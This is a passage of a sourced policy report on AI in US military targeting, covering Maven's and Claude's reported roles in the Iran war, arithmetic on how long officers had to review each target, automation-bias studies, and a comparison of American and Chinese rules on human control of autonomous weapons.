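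The middle column is based on remarks by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference on 12 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports Stanley's description of Maven as used in Iran. The right-hand column combines Klare's own account with Washington Post and Guardian reports, as summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site.

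| Step | What Stanley described | What the press and analysts reported |
|---|---|---|
| A commander asks for options | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list | Maven combined radar, imagery and communications into one picture of the battlefield | Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave coordinates and ranked them |
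| A specialist matches targets with weapons | Maven proposed munitions | Its proposals considered stocks and past results against similar targets |
| A lawyer advises on the consequences | Nothing specific | Software assessed the legal grounds for a strike |
| Planners turn the database into a war plan | Nothing specific | AI tools helped to plan bombing missions |
| Operations staff send orders to units | Maven identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed how it should attack | Nothing further |
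| Analysts assess the damage | Nothing specific | Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes |

Stanley was speaking at the vendor's own event, and he described what the system does in general, not which functions contributed to which strikes. The row on legal advice deserves the most caution because it relies only on press reporting, but it is also the most worrying if the report is right. A lawyer is meant to be an independent check, and one who reads an assessment drawn from the same database as the recommendation will inherit any mistake in that database.

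Stanley later made a more precise claim in sworn testimony attached to a June 2026 US Justice Department brief, which argued that an environmental lawsuit against xAI threatened the power supply for military AI. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports Stanley's statement that Maven had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. The testimony is strong evidence that Maven was central to the campaign, though the government had a reason to stress how much it needed AI.

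In the same testimony, Stanley credited Maven with the 2,000 targets and separately praised the efficiency that a government version of Grok had brought, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. That title and other headlines gave Grok credit for the strikes themselves. The dates also fit poorly with Grok's involvement. Bloomberg had counted more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, so the 96 hours were probably the first four days of the war. Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems on 11 March, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. Grok was probably added to Maven later, as a replacement for Claude.

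### What Claude did

Two sources familiar with the military's use of AI confirmed to CBS News that US forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, but the Pentagon had not said exactly how (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude built in, was helping to provide "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" (reprinted in The News International, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). People have often turned this into the claim that Claude chose the targets, which the sources did not say.

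Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on to Maven, which could already combine data and assess damage before large language models existed. Claude coordinates the other models and makes them simpler for the operator to use, but does not itself recommend targets. CSIS describes a larger role for language models in Maven. A former technology chief of the programme said that they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official at the agency then running part of Maven credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition.

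The two accounts are compatible if Claude mainly works on what other models have found. But an interface can still have a large influence, because an officer who asks for the most urgent missile sites and reads a short answer is relying on it to include everything important. The public record does not show how often officers in the Iran war checked the underlying images.

### The Venezuela raid

Evidence of AI's role in the capture of Maduro is far thinner. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said US forces used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, but noted that the military had previously used it to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. The Wall Street Journal's sources said US forces had access to Claude through Palantir, but Reuters could not verify this,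 according to its *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026).

The closest thing to official confirmation came from Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic. He said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid about the use of its AI (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir outside routine technical conversations. Such a question would not prove that the raid used Claude. Even if Axios' sources are right, Claude might have summarised documents or influenced a decision about the use of force, and only the second would be relevant to Jiang's objection.

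### Admiral Cooper's assurance

On the day Jiang's answer appeared, Admiral Cooper said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and on what not to shoot and when. The video was an update on the war, not a reply to China. He said AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but he named no system, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted.

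If Cooper's statement is accurate, it answers Jiang's objection to algorithms with power over life and death for the strikes in Iran, because no machine there attacked on its own authority. It does not answer the objection about excessive influence, because a person can make the final decision and still have no practical way to disagree with the list that software compiled or the weapon that software proposed. When Cooper said "seconds," he was talking about sifting data. He did not say that officers approved strikes that quickly.

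Cooper did not say how long officers typically spent on each target or how many proposals they rejected. Both figures would have made the assurance easier to judge. A low rejection rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that the list was excellent or that officers had stopped reading it. An inspector could find out which by adding known errors to the list and counting how many the officers catch.

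Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that final approval might not be enough to ensure human control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Some serving officers share part of this concern. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force credited AI with real gains in the war but argued that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

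### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that is one target every 86 seconds. Critics often take this as proof that nobody could have checked them properly, but the figure describes the whole force, and many people can review targets at once. The time available for each target is:

time per target = number of review teams × length of the period ÷ number of targets

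The table applies the formula to that first day, the 96 hours in Stanley's testimony, and the first 38 days, for which the White House counted more than 13,000 targets. The numbers of teams are assumptions for illustration.

| Period | Targets | One target every | Time each with 10 teams | Time each with 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
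| 96 hours | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 42 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Fourteen minutes might be enough to confirm a radar site in open desert but far too little to confirm a building on a crowded street. Seventy-two minutes would leave time for a serious debate about either target. The Pentagon has not published the number of teams, so outsiders cannot tell whether 10 or 50 is closer to the actual number.

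The calculation also assumes that all the reviewing happened during the period it covers, which is almost certainly wrong for the first day. Intelligence staffs build target databases before a war, and officers may have spent weeks examining many of the first thousand sites. The first-day figure, which is quoted most often, is therefore the weakest evidence of haste. Targets found during the fighting are a better test because nobody can have reviewed them in advance, but the published totals do not count them separately.

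An early review can become outdated as circumstances change. Preliminary findings suggest that this happened in Minab, where US forces on the first day hit a school that had once been part of a military base.

Other unknowns would shorten the review time per target. The totals include only targets that US forces struck, so if reviewers rejected one proposal for every one they approved, they had half as long for each. The formula also doesn't account for sleep or for targets that need a second look.

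Maven can also reduce the number of reviewers. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000, which supporters present as the software's great achievement. If the army uses this gain to cut staff, the number of teams in the formula falls as the number of targets rises. The exercise result reflects output, and a cell can match another's output while checking less.

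CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven, while Bloomberg quoted Cooper as saying the campaign was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two comparisons may use different measures. But if Cooper was even roughly comparing targets per day, the tenfold figure is too high, and US forces could already strike several hundred targets a day without Maven.

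The best-known claim about review times comes from Israel's war in Gaza. According to press reports, Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, policy determined how much the system influenced decisions. Commanders can set the required confidence so low that even careful reviewers make little difference.

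### Do soldiers defer to machines?

Until recently, most claims about automation bias in war rested on evidence from medicine and aviation. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when their automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. They stop checking because they so rarely find a mistake. On this evidence, improving Maven would reduce the number of wrong recommendations but make each remaining one harder to catch.

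Later experiments examined decisions to use force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants in two simulations decided whether the people they saw were enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then agreed or disagreed. The robot's advice was random, but participants changed their minds often enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. They were less willing to abandon a judgment that someone was a civilian than a judgment that someone was an enemy, so the robot's disagreement was less likely to lead them to kill than to spare someone. Random advice is useful for measuring misplaced trust because following it can't improve accuracy on average. But a military would not knowingly use a system that gives random advice, so the 20% is not an estimate of harm in war.

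Kahn and colleagues ran the closest test on future American officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most trials, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. In some trials the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in others as still being tested. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

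The main results come from the easier trials, in which a person could see the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right answer that the AI had given | 44.4% | 45.1% |

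The second row is the more useful measure of automation bias because people can make this error only when the advice is wrong. On either measure, cadets made the error about half as often as the public.

The last row probably overstates the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The trial counts suggest that the row includes people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

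The experiment probably makes human reviewers look more independent than they would be when using Maven, because every participant formed an opinion before seeing the machine's advice. A Maven operator whose screen already has a yellow box around a building sees the system's identification first and has to find reasons to reject it. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice. It could not test whether they overlook a danger because the system has raised no alarm, which is the other main form of automation bias.

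Israeli evidence more strongly suggests distrust of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers rather than the AI system, especially when many civilians were likely to die. The researchers found no automation bias.

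This result is important, partly because of who took part, and it contradicts the view that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine recommends. But the study measures a preference between two sources, and a soldier may trust a machine less than a colleague and still approve too many of the machine's mistakes. People who know that researchers are studying their decisions may also take more care than a tired officer would during a war. In an essay on this work, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) calls it a single study with clear limitations.

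### Training, explanations and delay

The West Point results are encouraging about training but do not isolate its effect, because people were not randomly assigned to become cadets. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds (77% correct, against 52% for the public), and they took the test three years later, after tools such as ChatGPT had become familiar. The statistical adjustment covers practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not every other difference between cadets and the public. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would make the error, so teaching people about the technology may matter less than teaching them to check habitually.

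Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they were told it was not. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response was sensible, but it relied on testing done by others. If the Pentagon waives tests to field models faster, as Hegseth's January memorandum allows, officers trained in this way will need to be told that the tests were waived.

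Explanations have a less straightforward effect. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information about the reasons for a recommendation closed the gap in trust between the AI and human officers. The abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation. But the problem there was too little trust in the AI. An explanation that makes people more willing to approve an AI's strikes will also make them more willing to approve its bad ones, unless it helps them tell the difference. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make users verify the output themselves worked best.

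A compulsory pause before approval is the obvious remedy for haste, but the West Point experiment did not test one. It had time limits but no minimum wait. A pause would help an officer who had something to check and a way to check it, but otherwise the officer would just reach the same answer a few minutes later.

### The case for more AI

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Giving the system more influence would have saved those people. Anyone who wants to limit AI's role in war decisions has to accept that human judgment is often worse than it appears in official statements, including Jiang's.

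AI can also give people more time to think. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that before the system existed, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, officers could use the time saved to consider the law and whether a strike is worth making, though Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds the qualifier "in a perfect world". In Iran, AI also cut the time needed to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the head of US Air Force special operations, whose remarks were reported by The Washington Institute.

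Speed helps a pilot under fire because delay is dangerous. It's less clearly an advantage when choosing which buildings to bomb from a list, where the attacker often decides how fast to go. There, the benefit depends on whether commanders use the time they save to review targets more closely or to strike more of them.

There is little evidence so far that better targeting technology spares civilians by itself. Shabibi examined US operations in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the software was introduced, but it is unclear whether the software was the cause because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes it contributed to. Still, the burden of proof is on those who promise more humane war.

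Shereshevsky is more worried about scale than about automation bias, which he did not find in his own experiments. The law of war never requires an army to hit every lawful target, and armies have held back partly because they could not find them all. He imagines a human staff that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. Even if every strike were legal and properly reviewed, the destruction could be far greater than before. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would show any more restraint without AI.

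Checking whether officers can say no would not reveal this kind of influence. Each officer could be free to reject any target but have no reason to, while the supply of targets determined the size of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, saw something like it in the Iran war. He told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Targeting systems help commanders find and strike more targets, but these systems did not address whether more strikes would win the war. By late November, after more than 13,000 targets, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

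## What human control of weapons means to each government

Jiang objected to algorithms having the power of life and death, and the English text of his answer called for human control of weapons. The two governments' written standards differ, although American officials appear to agree with him when they say that humans make the final decision. Under the Chinese standard, human control has to last as long as the weapon is operating, whereas the American standard concerns human judgment, which a commander can exercise entirely before launch. Neither government would ban a weapon just because it chooses whom to attack.

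### The American directive

The American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what remains for the operator to do, however simple or advanced the technology:

- An autonomous weapon system, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
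- An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank targets and time its own shot, provided that the operator keeps the choice of target.

A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if the operator picks the target and the unit's procedures make it likely that the missile will find only that target when its seeker switches on. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons.

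The directive requires that the people who command and operate any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that called the word flexible because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. An officer may therefore exercise all the judgment the directive requires before the weapon finds a target, for example by sending it for one hour into an area where only enemy armour is moving.

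No general rule in the directive requires a person to approve each attack. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the statement is wrong, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. The official may have meant only that a person always activates the weapon, but by that standard a landmine also has a human in the loop, because a person lays it.

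Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The officials have to verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or get new instructions from an operator. They also check the plans for testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review.

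Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised systems that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, from sudden or massed attack by firing at "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
3. Supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing at materiel.
4. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

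The 2023 rewrite added the third exemption. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption had made an armed robot dog easier to develop, because a gun that defends the robot itself can avoid the review if it fires only at equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". That waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules or its standard of human judgment, but Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive those too, because Congress did not write the directive.

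The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver, tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The public knows much less. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* found no reports that US forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offence, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The Pentagon is also not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous weapons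 concerned a future use.

### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order was part of NSPM-11, the memorandum that also set rules for AI vendors. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the order as a way to keep pace with the rapid development of AI.

By early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued a new version. The 2023 version is the latest that people outside the government can read, so they can't say what the revision changes. The Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it, since the law requires it to tell only the congressional committees. But it published the 2023 version, so a delay is more likely.

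Several Democrats in Congress feared that the administration would use the revision to weaken safety checks. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering and had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official and later co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, was less concerned. He expected the military to insist on reliable weapons and thought Congress could do more good by writing the human role into law.

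The Pentagon has reportedly revised a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets. In June, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) (roughly, "Media: Pentagon allows AI a greater role in choosing future military targets"), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, relayed a Western report about the revision. Under the current rules, people initiate an action. The revised doctrine reportedly foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates it under human control. This is weak evidence, because Sputnik was reporting second-hand and wrongly described Maven as a flight-control platform. If the report is right, the change could affect operations like those in Iran more than new wording in Directive 3000.09 would, because targeting doctrine governs the staff work that comes before a weapon is launched.

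### The Senate's proposed rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. On 10 June it finished a draft of the annual defence bill that keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is also more specific than the directive about what these phrases require. A system would need:

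- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it
- a way for them to intervene or end its operation
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets

None of these requires a person to approve each attack. But a general requirement that people be able to intervene would bring American rules closer to the Chinese position. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so that Hegseth's board could not change it, and create a register of failures and near misses.

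The committee proposed a flat ban on the military using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid the use of AI in nuclear targeting as well.

Much of the text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it Pentagon policy, subject to safeguards, "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", so the senators were not trying to slow the military down. The safeguards would depend heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose funding would be cut by two thirds under the department's budget request for the year.

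The Republican majority on the committee accepted the text, but Liang judged that its passage through Congress was uncertain. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let it decide most of the details.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the revision was overdue, Hegseth reorganised the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command is meant to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes and speed up buying. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

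The command is still mostly a plan. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it into initial operation, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs legislation. But in a 30 November memo described in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the team's leaders wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

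According to the memo, the command's mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which don't have to choose their own targets, despite what its name suggests. Pilots control many unmanned weapons by radio, so the command could buy hundreds of thousands of drones without fielding any that count as autonomous weapons under the directive. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing office that buys drones for all the services, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and according to CSIS the request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

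Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to "rapidly iterate" on equipment close to the front, as Ukraine does. That may be hard to do under the directive, which requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon, before development and again before use, if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it substantially outside what officials approved. A unit that changes its drones' software every few weeks could often need new reviews. The Pentagon would then have to review much faster, count fewer changes as substantial or grant waivers.

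### China's two classes of weapon

China set out its position in 2022 in a working paper for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese half of the paired glossaries that American and Chinese experts compiled, restates the five features of an unacceptable weapon:

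| Feature | Wording in the Chinese glossary |
|---|---|
| Lethality | "payloads and means sufficient to cause death" |
| Full autonomy | "No human intervention or control during the entire mission process" |
| Irreversibility | "No means to terminate once activated" |
| Indiscriminate killing | lethal tasks carried out "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets" |
| Evolution | learning and gaining functions through contact with the environment, "exceeding human prediction" |

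An unacceptable weapon "should meet, but not be limited to" these features. The most natural reading is that it must have all five. One feature cannot be enough, because lethality alone would outlaw a rifle. The test is then:

prohibited = lethal AND fully autonomous AND impossible to stop AND indiscriminate AND self-evolving

A weapon that lacks any one of these is outside the prohibited class. Suppose a state builds a lethal weapon that searches for targets without supervision, attacks whatever it finds and changes its own behaviour as it learns. Adding a working off switch would remove the third feature, even if nobody is watching closely enough to use the switch. The phrase "not be limited to" allows other readings. A state could argue that the five features are only typical and that four are enough, or that further conditions apply, which would make the class even smaller.

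A prohibition this narrow would barely constrain the major powers. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not predict or recall. In the working paper, China justified caution by saying that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate defence.

Acceptable weapons "should always remain under human control", allow people to intervene "at any time", and comply with the law of war. Many weapons would be neither acceptable nor prohibited as unacceptable, and the two definitions provide no rule for them. A drone that attacks only tanks, for example, is not indiscriminate, so it does not meet the definition of unacceptable. But if it is out of radio contact for its last ten minutes, nobody can intervene during that time, so it does not meet the definition of acceptable either.

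The official standards compare as follows:

| | United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | China, working paper (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | weapons "should always remain under human control" |
| Stopping the weapon | for AI, "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | people can intervene "at any time" |
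| Types of weapon prohibited | none | those with all five features |
| Status | binding on the US military, but the Pentagon can change it | a proposal to other states |

The American text is a working rule that specifies officials, tests and paperwork, while the Chinese paper describes what states should agree to and is not an instruction to the PLA.

### What the glossaries add

Neither glossary is official. The Brookings Institution, which published the American one, says so. The Chinese one may still be a useful guide to military thinking, because two scholars from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels helped compile it.

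The American and Chinese experts differ most on "meaningful human control", a phrase often used by people who want limits on autonomous weapons. The American experts list three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested and its operators properly trained. All three conditions can be met before launch. The Chinese experts, who note that the phrase is not an official military term, understand it to mean that people confirm what the system is doing at critical points, "such as target verification, targeting, and before executing a strike". That is stricter than either government's official standard, and it is the only one of these definitions that would require a person to approve each attack.

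Other entries in the Chinese glossary are more permissive. In "operation authorization", people give an AI system authority to make decisions and act within a defined scope, under human supervision. In "target confirmation", the AI system itself checks that a target is legitimate under the law of war. The nearest American entry, "target validation", also includes a legal check, but it describes a stage in a military staff's work. The Chinese entries are consistent if the machine checks the target first and a person then checks the machine's result. Tsinghua CISS has a term for that second step, "decision confirmation", but the definition mentions only "processes and mechanisms", not whether a person carries them out.

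### Three weapons under both standards

In three of the four cases below, a weapon does something on its own. In the fourth, a person approves a target list that software has made. The entries in the Chinese column are based on the assumption that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features.

| Case | Under the American directive | Under the Chinese paper |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's missile defence on automatic | autonomous, but exempt from senior review | not prohibited; acceptable if the crew can stop it |
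| A drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link | semi-autonomous if an operator had already chosen the target | not prohibited; fails the test of intervention "at any time" |
| A swarm sent to destroy a class of vehicle in a set area | autonomous, and needs senior review | not prohibited; acceptable if people can recall it and it obeys the law |
| A person approving a machine-made target list | no senior review | no rule |

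The ship's missile defense is the easiest case. Missiles can arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot, so the crew switches the system to automatic and supervises. Both governments' standards permit this, and it raises few ethical concerns because an incoming missile has nobody on board. The danger is that the system could mistake an airliner for a missile. The crew could stop the system between shots, but perhaps not during the few seconds that one shot takes, so it is only loosely true that they can stop it "at any time". The automatic mode clearly fails the Chinese experts' definition of meaningful human control, because no person confirms each shot. A navy that expects massed missile attacks could hardly operate under that definition.

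Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on when it loses contact. If the operator has already chosen a target, the drone is doing what a homing missile does, and the directive treats the final approach as "terminal guidance". For example, early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that circles before diving at its target, could pursue a selected target without a data link, according to Just Security. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target and the drone then finds its own, it is acting as an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must plan for, so a lost link does not excuse an unintended attack.

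Read literally, the Chinese standard is stricter in this case, because nobody can intervene once the link is lost. But the PLA also has many missiles that their crews cannot recall after firing, so China presumably either does not regard such missiles as autonomous weapons or does not mean "at any time" literally. The working paper's definitions do not make clear which.

Real incidents are hard to classify. A UN report in 2021 described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U drone is also fully autonomous. CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" too, but says in the preceding sentence that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

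The swarm is the case closest to Jiang's objection. A commander chooses an area and a kind of vehicle, and software selects which vehicles to destroy and therefore which crews die. The U.S. Department of Defense directive counts a "particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. A swarm sent to destroy every tank of one model is therefore an autonomous weapon, which the directive permits if it passes the senior review or the deputy secretary waives that review.

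The classification becomes unclear if the tanks move. Just Security describes a brigade launching a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The weapon starts as semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If it searches the area for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation, it does much the same thing as a swarm sent against a class of vehicle, but without the senior review. The directive does not settle whether the original selection still counts.

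The Chinese paper does not prohibit the swarm if people can recall it, or if it attacks only the vehicles it was sent to find. The swarm fits the Chinese experts' glossary entry for "operation authorization" well, but it fails their definition of meaningful human control unless a person confirms each strike, so whether they would approve of it depends on which entry is applied.

A promise to keep weapons under human control is difficult to verify, whichever government makes it, because the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its settings and the unit's procedures. Inspectors could not tell which by examining the hardware. The American company Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drones as able to complete a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack.

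### Software that only recommends

Both standards give the least guidance on the fourth case, which is also how US commanders described their use of AI in Iran. The directive covers only weapon systems, and the usual view is that a targeting program on a server is not one. But the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system, which the Brookings Institution reproduces, includes "all related equipment" and services, so a lawyer could argue that Maven is part of the weapon it directs.

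Even if Maven did count, it would be semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets, and would need no senior review. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" or group "for engagement". By that definition, when software identifies a building, ranks it and proposes a bomb, the software has arguably selected the target and the operator has only agreed. The directive does not specify how much the operator must do for the choice to count as theirs.

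CSIS proposes extending the definition to any software agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a gap by covering a future system that orders strikes by itself. It would not affect target lists that a person approves, because even a brief approval is a human intervention. The evidence from Iran and from the experiments on automation bias concerns such cases, in which an officer still gives approval but may be unable to contradict the software's output.

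The United States does have general principles for this kind of software, but enforcement is weak. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles cover all its AI, for business as well as war, and require staff to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found staffing and coordination problems in the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI. By February, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, and the office responsible for oversight had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Officials also acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*,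 2026).

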